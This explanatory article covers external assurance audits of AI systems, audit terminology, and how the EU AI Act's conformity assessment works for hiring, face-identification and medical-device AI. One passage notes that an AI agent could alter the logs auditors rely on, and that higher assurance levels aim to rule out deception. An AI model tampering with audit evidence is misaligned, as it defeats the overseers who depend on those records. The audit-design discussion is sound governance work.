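# External assurance audits of AI systems and their role in conformity assessment

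## What an external assurance audit is

In an external assurance audit, an independent outside party checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion for others to rely on. A familiar example is the audit of a company's accounts. Lawmakers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an outside audit every year.

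An external assurance audit is often one step in conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets the requirements that apply to it. Each can also happen without the other, since the law may let a maker assess its own product and a company may pay for an audit that no law requires. Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI when Ema, Sato and colleagues wrote *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), so auditors there had to decide the purpose, scope and timing of each AI audit themselves.

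### The auditee, the auditor and the people who rely on the result

An audit of this kind needs at least three parties. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. For an AI system, these are usually the company that built or runs it (the auditee), the auditor, and whoever will act on the auditor's report, such as a regulator, an employer choosing software or perhaps a job applicant. Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user. The company can be one of the intended users, but not the only one. It can also hire the auditor, which is normal in financial auditing and is the source of most concerns about independence.

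The users want an outsider's assessment because they cannot examine the system themselves. An applicant rejected by a screening tool sees only the rejection. The employer who bought the tool sees its scores, but rarely the data behind them or the vendor's test results. The vendor can see all of this but has a reason to describe it favourably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, describes a mismatch in which companies have access but lack credibility, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack the access needed to judge the risk. If a company gives such an outsider access on agreed terms, the resulting audit can in principle be both informed and credible.

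The same paper argues that audits have economic value when buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. In that situation, the careful developer bears higher costs, while the careless one makes the same claims more cheaply. A credible audit would make the difference visible, and one audit would spare many buyers the expense of separate investigations. The audit must be strict enough to distinguish the two developers, because a lenient one would pass both.

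### First, second and third parties

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), the terminology standard of the two main international standards bodies. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", which includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification. The result can also be that the requirements are not fulfilled.

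In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the provider of the product or the organisation under assessment. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who performs an internal audit on a company's behalf is still doing first-party work, because the company controls the audit. The standard also separates independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent auditor can still lack impartiality, for instance because they hope to be hired again next year.

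Writers on AI use these words less carefully. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls an audit "second-party" if the company contracted the auditor, and counts only an auditor who comes entirely from outside as a third party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies "third party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department. It is therefore hard to judge how much weight a "third-party audit" in a company's publicity deserves without knowing who employed the assessor and on what terms.

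A successful assessment ends in a statement, which is called a declaration if the system's maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. An accredited body might, for example, certify a hiring tool. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee. The EU's AI Act accepts the provider's own assessment for many high-risk systems and requires a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, to assess some others.

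### What "assurance" adds

The term "assurance" comes from accounting. ISAE 3000 defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion intended to raise users' confidence in how something was evaluated against criteria. The company may do the evaluation and have the practitioner check it, or the practitioner may do the evaluation as well. Consulting is not assurance, because the consultant's product is advice to the client.

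The standard recognises two levels of assurance, neither of which amounts to certainty. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low and then gives a positive opinion, for example that a vendor's bias figures are free from material misstatement. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A hurried reader may mistake "nothing came to our attention" for "in our opinion the figures are correct", which is a much stronger claim.

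According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3000 for assurance of sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. ISAE 3000 stays in use for other non-financial subjects, which would include AI systems, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

### Five ways of examining one hiring tool

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish audits that can support assurance from the many other things people call audits. All six list an affiliation with BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have both practical experience and a commercial interest. They propose the "criterion audit", an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or standard. An evaluation counts as a criterion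 audit only if the assessor is independent, has formal access to the system, uses criteria that were public beforehand, and reaches a definite outcome.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores applicants from their CVs. The vendor's engineers run it on several thousand old applications and find that it recommends 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women. This test is a model evaluation, and its results may later serve as evidence in an audit, but nobody has yet compared them with a requirement.

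A journalist might test the same tool from outside by submitting pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The journalist is independent and may well look for something the vendor would never have asked an auditor to examine. Lam and colleagues value such work for exposing flaws and forcing companies to respond, but they follow earlier writers in not counting it as an audit, because the investigator has no formal access. This also makes practical sense, because although a difference in scores within a pair would be a finding, matching scores would show very little about whether the tool complies with the law.

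In an internal audit, the vendor's own compliance staff check the system. They can see everything, and they may be strict. In SR 11-7, its guidance on banks' models, the US Federal Reserve recommends a review team separate from the one that develops or uses the model. The weakness of internal auditors is that they answer to the company. Lam and colleagues also count outside contractors as internal auditors when there are no robust safeguards against conflicts of interest, much as ISO/IEC do with the controlled consultant.

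An impact assessment usually comes earlier. Before release, the vendor asks whom the tool could harm (for example, people with gaps in their employment through illness) and ranks the risks. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The assessment can reveal dangers that no existing law mentions, but it has no pass mark, so applicants and regulators cannot use it to determine whether the tool is acceptable.

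In an external assurance audit, the vendor gives an independent auditor its documents and test results, or lets the auditor run the tests. The auditor compares this evidence with public criteria and states whether the tool meets them. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays it under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also require the auditor's results to be at least partly public.

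| Activity | Independent assessor | Formal access | Criteria public beforehand | Definite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Usually not | Usually | Not necessarily | Measurements only |
| Journalist's investigation | Yes | No | No | Findings, but no ruling on compliance |
| Internal audit | No | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| Impact assessment | Usually not | Usually | Seldom | No, a list of risks |
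| External assurance audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests rank these activities by how much an outsider can safely conclude from them, not by how much each one uncovers. A tool can pass a narrow audit and still do harm that an impact assessment would have caught.

HireVue advertised its hiring product as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and HireVue required anyone who wanted to read the result on its website to sign a nondisclosure agreement first. The German Marshall Fund calls it "audit-washing" when a company takes credit for scrutiny that was not independent or was otherwise inadequate.

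### How loosely researchers use the word

Specialists have not agreed on where an audit stops and assurance starts. Kim and colleagues define an audit as a review of what a deployed system has done, and say it tends to be punitive. They define assurance as work that continues through the system's whole life, covers how the system is built as well as its results, and aims to improve it. Lam and colleagues use the two words together for a single activity that ends in a pass or a fail.

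In their August 2026 review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon looked for "system integration audits", which examine how an AI system's components work together or how the system works with other systems and its surroundings. They followed PRISMA-ScR, a standard protocol for reviews that map a field, and chose not to impose a definition of "audit". They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, which gave 4,259 documents, and kept 58 after screening.

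Of those 58, 65.5 per cent only conceptualised or proposed an audit. The word "auditor" appeared in 44.8 per cent, and most had no external, independent one; nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. End-users had a leading role in 39.7 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and about a third produced a yes-or-no or similarly discrete result. Davis and colleagues compared this with aerospace, where integration audits have external auditors and a fixed standard, and concluded that the AI audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

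The figures cover only a small part of the research literature. The reviewers left out ISO and IEEE standards, and their databases favour academic work over industry's. Commercial audits would be hard to find this way anyway. Lam and colleagues point out that most auditors publish neither their procedures nor their results, often because of client confidentiality. The review is therefore poor evidence about what paid auditors do, but it is good evidence that readers can infer almost nothing from the word "audit" in a paper's title about who did the checking or against what criteria.

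### What AI auditing borrows from accounting

Lam and colleagues draw much of the design of the criterion audit from financial auditing. As in financial auditing, trained and accredited auditors follow a code of ethics and conflict-of-interest rules, give an opinion on compliance with a published standard, and report publicly. Lam and colleagues also list protections that could help enforce auditors' independence, such as a ban on selling other services to the same client and legal liability for false assurance.

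The first required financial audits, in mid-19th-century England, protected shareholders against misconduct by directors, according to a short history by the German Marshall Fund. The auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or set training. American accountants began to organise around 1900, and after the crash of 1929 Congress required public companies to produce audited statements. A dedicated body to oversee audits came only with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. This history suggests that the law can require audits decades before there is any way to ensure their quality, and AI auditing looks to be at that early stage.

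The analogy with financial auditing is also imperfect. Accounts record past transactions, mostly in money, under rules that the profession has refined for generations. Fairness in a hiring tool, by contrast, has several competing measures, and scholars disagree about which to use. Developers also retrain models after release, so the system in use may no longer be the one the auditor examined.

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a deeper objection, which applies to audits of any kind. People who do not trust a company ask for an auditor. They cannot observe the auditor's work any better than the company's, so they must trust the auditor, and when that trust fails they ask for somebody to audit the auditors. Power called this a "regress of mistrust". Accreditation adds such a check on auditors, but it does not end the regress by itself, because under ISO/IEC's definition an accreditation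 body's authority may come from contracts or market acceptance as well as from government.

Lam and colleagues propose that auditors publish their criteria and main results so that readers can judge part of the work for themselves. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution. It leaves a large gap because the underlying evidence normally stays confidential. Legal liability also helps by giving auditors something to lose if their work is poor. Financial auditors can be liable to third parties and regulators for misstatements they fail to identify. It is harder to show that an AI auditor fell short, because nobody has settled what a competent AI audit includes.

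AI extends the regress when the evidence comes from the system under audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some autonomy), its provider or its host could alter the logs on which an auditor relies. An auditor who uses AI agents for checking may also have to run them on the auditee's computers. The paper proposes grading independence instead of merely declaring it. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies a similar idea to the whole audit, with four assurance levels that state which assumptions a reader must accept. At the higher levels, auditors assume less and check more of the company's claims directly, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error. These audits cost more and take longer.

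## Finding out whether EU law requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment, and for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider does it alone.

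The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 on regulated products, made notified bodies easier to designate and postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's unofficial marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act with these changes.

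### Which systems are high-risk, and which procedure applies

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. It applies only if those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. Article 6(2) covers "stand-alone" systems whose intended use appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

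The provider makes this classification itself. Under Article 6(3), it may conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. It must document that conclusion before release, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The entry must still name the Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to include a short summary of its reasons for relying on that condition.

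The conformity assessment procedure for a high-risk system depends on its category and, for biometrics and some products, on harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system built to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. If the standards bodies don't produce the standards requested, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect.

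| High-risk system | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (employment, credit, policing and others) | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), with harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
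| AI in a product under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body for that product |

A system that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Annex III includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The vendor of a tool that ranks applicants cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles individuals. Employment is point 4 of the annex, so the vendor must use the internal control procedure, whether or not it applies harmonised standards. The vendor may also hire an outside auditor, but an audit would not replace the vendor's own assessment.

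The vendor needs two things before it can start. One is a quality management system, a written set of policies and procedures for doing its work consistently. Article 17 lists thirteen matters it must cover, including design control, testing before and after development, data management, risk management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. The effort should be proportionate to the company's size. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do.

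The other is the technical documentation that Annex IV describes. It covers the tool's purpose and versions, its design choices and trade-offs, where the training data came from, how the vendor tested the tool, and how accurate it is for particular groups of people. The vendor must include signed and dated test reports and the metrics it used to assess potentially discriminatory effects. It must also list the harmonised standards it applied, or describe in detail how it met the requirements without them.

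Annex VI then asks the vendor to carry out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's technical requirements. These are the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
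3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool in use, match the documentation.

Annex VI has no rule about who in the company does this work, so the engineers who built the tool may also check it. It sets no numerical pass mark either. In the earlier example, where a tool recommends 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women, the vendor would have to record that result in its documentation but would decide for itself whether it was acceptable.

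If the vendor is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility. The declaration identifies the tool, states that it complies with the Act, and names any standards the vendor relied on. The vendor keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. The vendor then adds the CE marking, in digital form for software, and enters the tool in the EU database with a copy of the declaration. Nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the tool goes on sale.

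If a notified body has carried out the assessment, its identification number must follow the CE marking. An employer comparing products can use this to tell whether an outside assessor was involved. A hiring tool assessed under Annex VI will not have a number.

### A remote face-identification system

A system that compares faces in camera footage with a database, without the people in the footage taking part, is a remote biometric identification system under point 1 of Annex III. A passport gate that only confirms that a traveller is who they claim to be falls outside this category. The Act bans some uses of face identification, and no assessment can make those uses lawful.

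If the company has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the technical requirements, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied the standards only in part, or if it has not applied the available common specifications. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, a notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

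The idea seems to be that a detailed standard can replace an outsider's judgement. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, a company would have to interpret that word itself and then decide whether it had complied with its own interpretation.

An assessment by a notified body under Annex VII goes as follows:

1. The company applies to one notified body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. It hands over its technical documentation and the records of its quality management system.
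2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as it needs to, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.
4. It may ask for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
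5. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it may make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including the model's parameters.
6. It issues a certificate, or refuses one and explains why in detail. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before it applies again.
7. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically and may test the certified system again.

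The company then signs the declaration and adds the CE marking, just as the hiring vendor did. The company stays responsible for the system's compliance even though an outsider has assessed it.

The company can choose any notified body designated for this type of system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. In an emergency, police can put a system into service first and request authorisation to skip the assessment during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results.

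Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems. These include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform. The Commission must have a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf, and the notified body bills the provider.

### The state of the harmonised standards

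Whether a face-identification company has a choice today therefore depends on how far CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, and JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, have progressed. Their first standard for the Act is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers quality management. The two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation.

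After the standards bodies publish the standard, the Official Journal must also cite it before it creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Journal had cited it, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the engineering news site Ingenieros.es. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October.

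EN 18286 does not yet affect whether a provider needs an outside assessor, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." A biometrics provider may assess itself only if it applies standards for the technical requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is in Section 3. The standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still to come when CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 in July, and in October EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act. A face-identification company that went through the Article 43 conformity assessment at that point would have needed a notified body, however closely it followed EN 18286.

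The Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback, but only under certain conditions. The standards bodies must have refused its request, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate, and the Commission must expect no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable time. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for standards and clearer rules on common specifications (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It hopes to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, which would still be slow for AI.

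The Omnibus added a duty for the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. Osborne Clarke noted some doubt about whether this replaced the older duty to request standards for all the technical requirements. The Official Journal text describes the new wording as "added", so the older duty remains.

These standards have unusual legal weight because they shape what a provider checks when it assesses itself and, in biometrics, determine whether anyone else checks. It therefore matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

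### AI inside a medical device

The third example is software that reads brain scans and alerts doctors to a possible stroke. Its maker starts from the EU's Medical Devices Regulation instead of Annex III. That regulation classifies devices by risk. Makers of most devices in class I, the lowest, can declare conformity themselves, while higher classes need a notified body. Diagnostic software like this belongs in a higher class, so the AI Act also treats it as high-risk.

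The maker goes through a single assessment under the medical device procedure, in which the notified body also checks the AI Act's technical requirements. The Omnibus made clear that this assessment must also cover the quality management system under Article 17, which the maker can build into the quality system it already runs for medical devices. The notified body has the same powers over data, tests and models as in Annex VII, and carries out the same periodic audits. At the end, the maker signs a single declaration covering both laws.

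Not all AI in a medical device is high-risk. A feature that only makes the device more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection than the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, which would leave less to check.

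Makers of other products have more room for self-assessment. For example, a toy maker can avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards that cover all the toy-safety requirements. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the maker keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. The Omnibus confirmed that adding AI does not in itself force a maker to use a notified body. Article 43 no longer covers machinery, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

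### The start dates and the shortage of assessors

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool and the face-identification system, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as the stroke software. The Omnibus postponed the provider's duty to undergo a conformity assessment but not Article 43 itself, so a provider can go through the procedure early.

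The delay also exempts some systems beyond the new deadlines. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 does not have to assess it at all until the vendor significantly changes the design. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Union's legislators attributed the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up authorities and conformity assessment arrangements in the member states. They concluded that keeping the old dates would have raised costs too much. Every member state must have a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which supervises systems on the market. The deadline for naming both was 2 August 2025, nearly a year before the legislators cited these delays. They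 did not say how many authorities or notified bodies were in place. The Commission publishes the list of notified bodies, and a provider should check it before planning a launch, because a body designated for one type of system may not be able to assess another.

The Omnibus is meant to increase the supply of assessors. An organisation that wants to work under both the AI Act and a product law can now apply once and be assessed once, where the product law provides for this. It can reuse documents from earlier designations. The Omnibus also introduced codes that show what each body may assess: eleven for product laws, three for biometrics and eight for types of technology. The body that assesses the face-identification system would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video.

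Existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products can assess AI straight away if their earlier vetting covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this power as lasting 18 months, which end half a year before the rules for AI in products start to apply. The arrangement will help makers who want an early assessment more than those who wait until 2028, unless the authorities process the new applications quickly.

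### Should providers assess their own high-risk systems?

In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the Commission's draft of the Act and called for third-party assessment to be the general rule for high-risk AI. The legislators kept self-assessment for most stand-alone systems. They explained in the recitals to the 2024 Act that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety but these systems posed different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should stay limited at least at first. Supporters of self-assessment also argue that providers know their own systems best.

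The critics object mainly to the vendor's incentives. A vendor that has spent two years on a hiring tool loses money if the tool fails its conformity assessment, and under Annex VI the vendor decides whether it fails. Vague requirements make this worse, because even a company acting in good faith can settle every doubtful question in its own favour. Harmonised standards will narrow that discretion, but a company could still apply them dishonestly.

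The Act addresses this through supervision after release, when authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and impose fines. That could work well for a product whose failures are easy to see. It is less reassuring for a hiring tool, because rejected applicants have little chance of discovering that the ranking was biased, and so little reason to complain. Supervision also depends on the market surveillance authorities, and member states were late in setting some of them up. If outside assessors are too scarce to check systems before release, it is hard to be confident that supervisors will catch the bad ones afterwards.

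Providers know their systems best, but this does not show that outside assessors are unnecessary. A notified body starts from the provider's own documentation and tests, and runs its own tests only if the provider's are unsatisfactory. The procedure therefore uses the provider's knowledge and adds a review by someone who did not build the system. The provider's greater knowledge would be a stronger objection if the assessor had to work without the provider's help.

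The scarcity of assessors is a better argument for self-assessment. If the Act had required a notified body for every hiring, credit and education system from the start, providers might have waited years for an appointment or received hurried assessments from people with little experience of AI. But the shortage is partly a result of the Act. None of the designation codes covers stand-alone hiring, credit or education tools, because no such system needs a notified body, so assessors have little reason under the Act to build that expertise. Scarcity is a good reason to introduce outside assessment gradually, but it isn't enough on its own to justify leaving these systems to self-assessment permanently.

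The critics can expect too much of notified bodies. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which also creates a conflict of interest. Where no standards exist, a notified body has no better criteria than the provider for deciding what "appropriate" accuracy means, although it has less reason to be generous.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of activity self-assessment is. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2022), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, argued that the Commission's draft amounted to a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although it did not use that name. They treat the assessment before release and the monitoring afterwards as two parts of one auditing process. This view is helpful for reading Annex VI because it draws attention to the evidence a provider must create and keep. A regulator who opens the file three years later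 should find signed test reports and the reasoning behind design choices.

In ISO/IEC terms, internal control under Annex VI is a first-party assessment that ends in the provider's own declaration. It also fails Lam and colleagues' test for a criterion audit because the assessor is not independent. Only the notified body's assessment under Annex VII comes close to an external assurance audit. Mökander and colleagues recognised this weakness and called for checkable criteria in place of vague concepts, and for stronger safeguards around internal checks. Harmonised standards are addressing the first request, but slowly. The Omnibus left Annex VI unchanged, so it still does not require the people who check a system to be different from those who built it. Annex VI could require such a separation, like the one the US Federal Reserve recommends for banks' models, without involving notified bodies.

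Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to hiring tools and the other stand-alone systems that now rely on internal control. For example, it could require an outside check of a hiring tool's bias tests and leave the rest to the vendor. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The Commission will struggle to judge how well internal control works if the files stay with the providers. Market surveillance authorities could help by examining a random sample of the files once the rules apply, instead of waiting for complaints.

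## Dividing the work between company compliance staff and the external auditor

By the time an external audit begins, the company's engineers have usually tested the system, its compliance staff may have reviewed those tests, and a larger company may also have an internal audit department. The auditor has to decide how much of this work to use and how much to repeat. Repeating everything would make the audit slow and expensive, but if the auditor repeats nothing, the audit provides little assurance beyond the company's own claims.

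### The three lines and the outsider

Most listed companies use the Three Lines Model to organise their internal checks, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The IIA, the international association of internal auditors, published the model as an update of its older "Three Lines of Defense" (IIA, 2020). It released a new version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), which keeps the core structure, according to a summary by the adviser Doug Mims, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026).

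The first line is the people who build, sell and run the product, and who are responsible for its risks. At the vendor of a hiring tool, these are the engineers and product managers who choose the training data, run the bias tests and decide when a new version is ready. Their work produces design documents, test results and logs.

The second line is the compliance, legal, security and risk staff, who advise the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The vendor's compliance officer might work out what the law requires, keep a list of known risks, and ask why the bias test left out applicants over 50. These staff write policies, risk assessments and review notes. The IIA stressed in the earlier version of its model that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their advice is part of management's decisions. For example, a compliance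 officer who approved the test plan has a reason to defend it later.

Internal audit is the third line. It answers to the board of directors, which should approve its plan, hire and fire its head, and meet with that person without management present. Internal auditors examine whether the other controls work. For example, they might check whether engineers ran the bias test before each release, and whether a bad result ever delayed one. Their reports and working papers may be the most useful internal evidence for the external auditor, who writes for people outside the company.

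In AI companies these roles are easy to confuse. Schuett points out that "internal audit" in corporate governance means the board-level function just described, while elsewhere it means any audit by a company's own staff. A "responsible AI" team that reports to the head of product does internal audits only in the broader sense. Schuett argues that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, need the board-level kind. Without it, directors depend on management for information about the risks. He concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

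Under the IIA's professional standards, the head of internal audit should coordinate with external assurance providers and consider relying on their work. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which only 9 per cent reported a mature effort to combine the work of these functions, while 60 per cent of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. The survey was not specific to AI companies, but it suggests that an external auditor should not expect well-organised internal records.

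### The records that internal work leaves behind

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), an influential early proposal, describes an internal audit that a company performs before it launches a system. All the authors except Raji worked at Google. The audit borrows from aerospace and medicine, where manufacturers must be able to show how they made each design decision. Its five stages, known as SMACTR, are scoping, mapping, artifact collection (the artifacts are documents), testing and reflection.

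| Stage | Main records | Who writes them | What an external auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and a statement of principles; ethical review and social impact assessment | Product team; internal auditors | What the company intended, and which harms it foresaw |
| Mapping | List of people involved, system overview, interviews, first analysis of possible failures | Mostly internal auditors | Whom to interview, and how the parts fit together |
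| Artifact collection | Datasheets on the data and "model cards" on the model's performance; a checklist of missing documents | Product team; internal auditors | What the company knew about its data and its model's limits |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity | Internal auditors | Which tests the company ran, and why it chose them |
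| Reflection | Plan for repairs; design history file; summary report | Internal auditors and engineers | What the company did about the problems it found |

Raji and colleagues illustrate internal auditing with an imaginary consultancy and two clients. One client wants a camera that takes a picture when people smile. The internal auditors find that the training photographs underrepresent older people, since 78 per cent show people aged 45 or under, and that the camera could exclude autistic people or people from cultures where smiling for photographs is unusual. The consultancy can retrain the model on more varied data and keep the smile trigger off unless a user agrees to it. The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where an error may break up a family or leave a child in danger. In this case, the audit may lead the consultancy to stall or cancel the project before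 launch, which is no longer possible when an external auditor comes in after launch.

The design history file is probably the most valuable record for an outsider, because it collects the other documents so that a reader can reconstruct the key decisions in order. Raji and colleagues expected third parties to use such records, partly because external auditors at the time often could only query the finished system and had no access to training data or intermediate models.

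Raji and colleagues' framework predates most of the law on AI audits, and an external auditor should use its records carefully. Internal auditors may make a product team write missing documents after the fact, or write them themselves. Late documents are better than none, but a datasheet reconstructed the week before the audit is weak evidence of what the engineers knew when they chose the data. The internal auditors also help write the repair plan, which makes it harder for them to judge the repairs later. And the company measures itself against its own declared principles, so a tool could satisfy them and still break the law. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and describe internal audit as only one part of a wider system of checks.

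### Should the auditor run the tests?

Lam and colleagues describe two ways for an external auditor to work. In direct assessment, the auditor does the testing, with full or supervised access to the model. In indirect verification, the company does the testing and submits evidence, and the auditor judges whether the tests were good enough and the evidence is true. Their criterion audit is based on indirect verification.

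One argument for having the company test its algorithms and external auditors review the tests is efficiency. A company may use hundreds of algorithms, and auditors can review existing tests faster than they can design new ones. Another argument is independence. Somebody has to judge whether the testing was rigorous, and auditors who did the testing would be judging their own work.

Under this arrangement, the auditor sees only what the company chose to test. Suppose the hiring vendor tests its tool for differences between men and women and gets an excellent result, but never tests how it treats people with a gap in their employment. Every document in the file could be accurate, and the auditor could approve them all without learning that the second test was never run. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends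 that auditors be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's approach.

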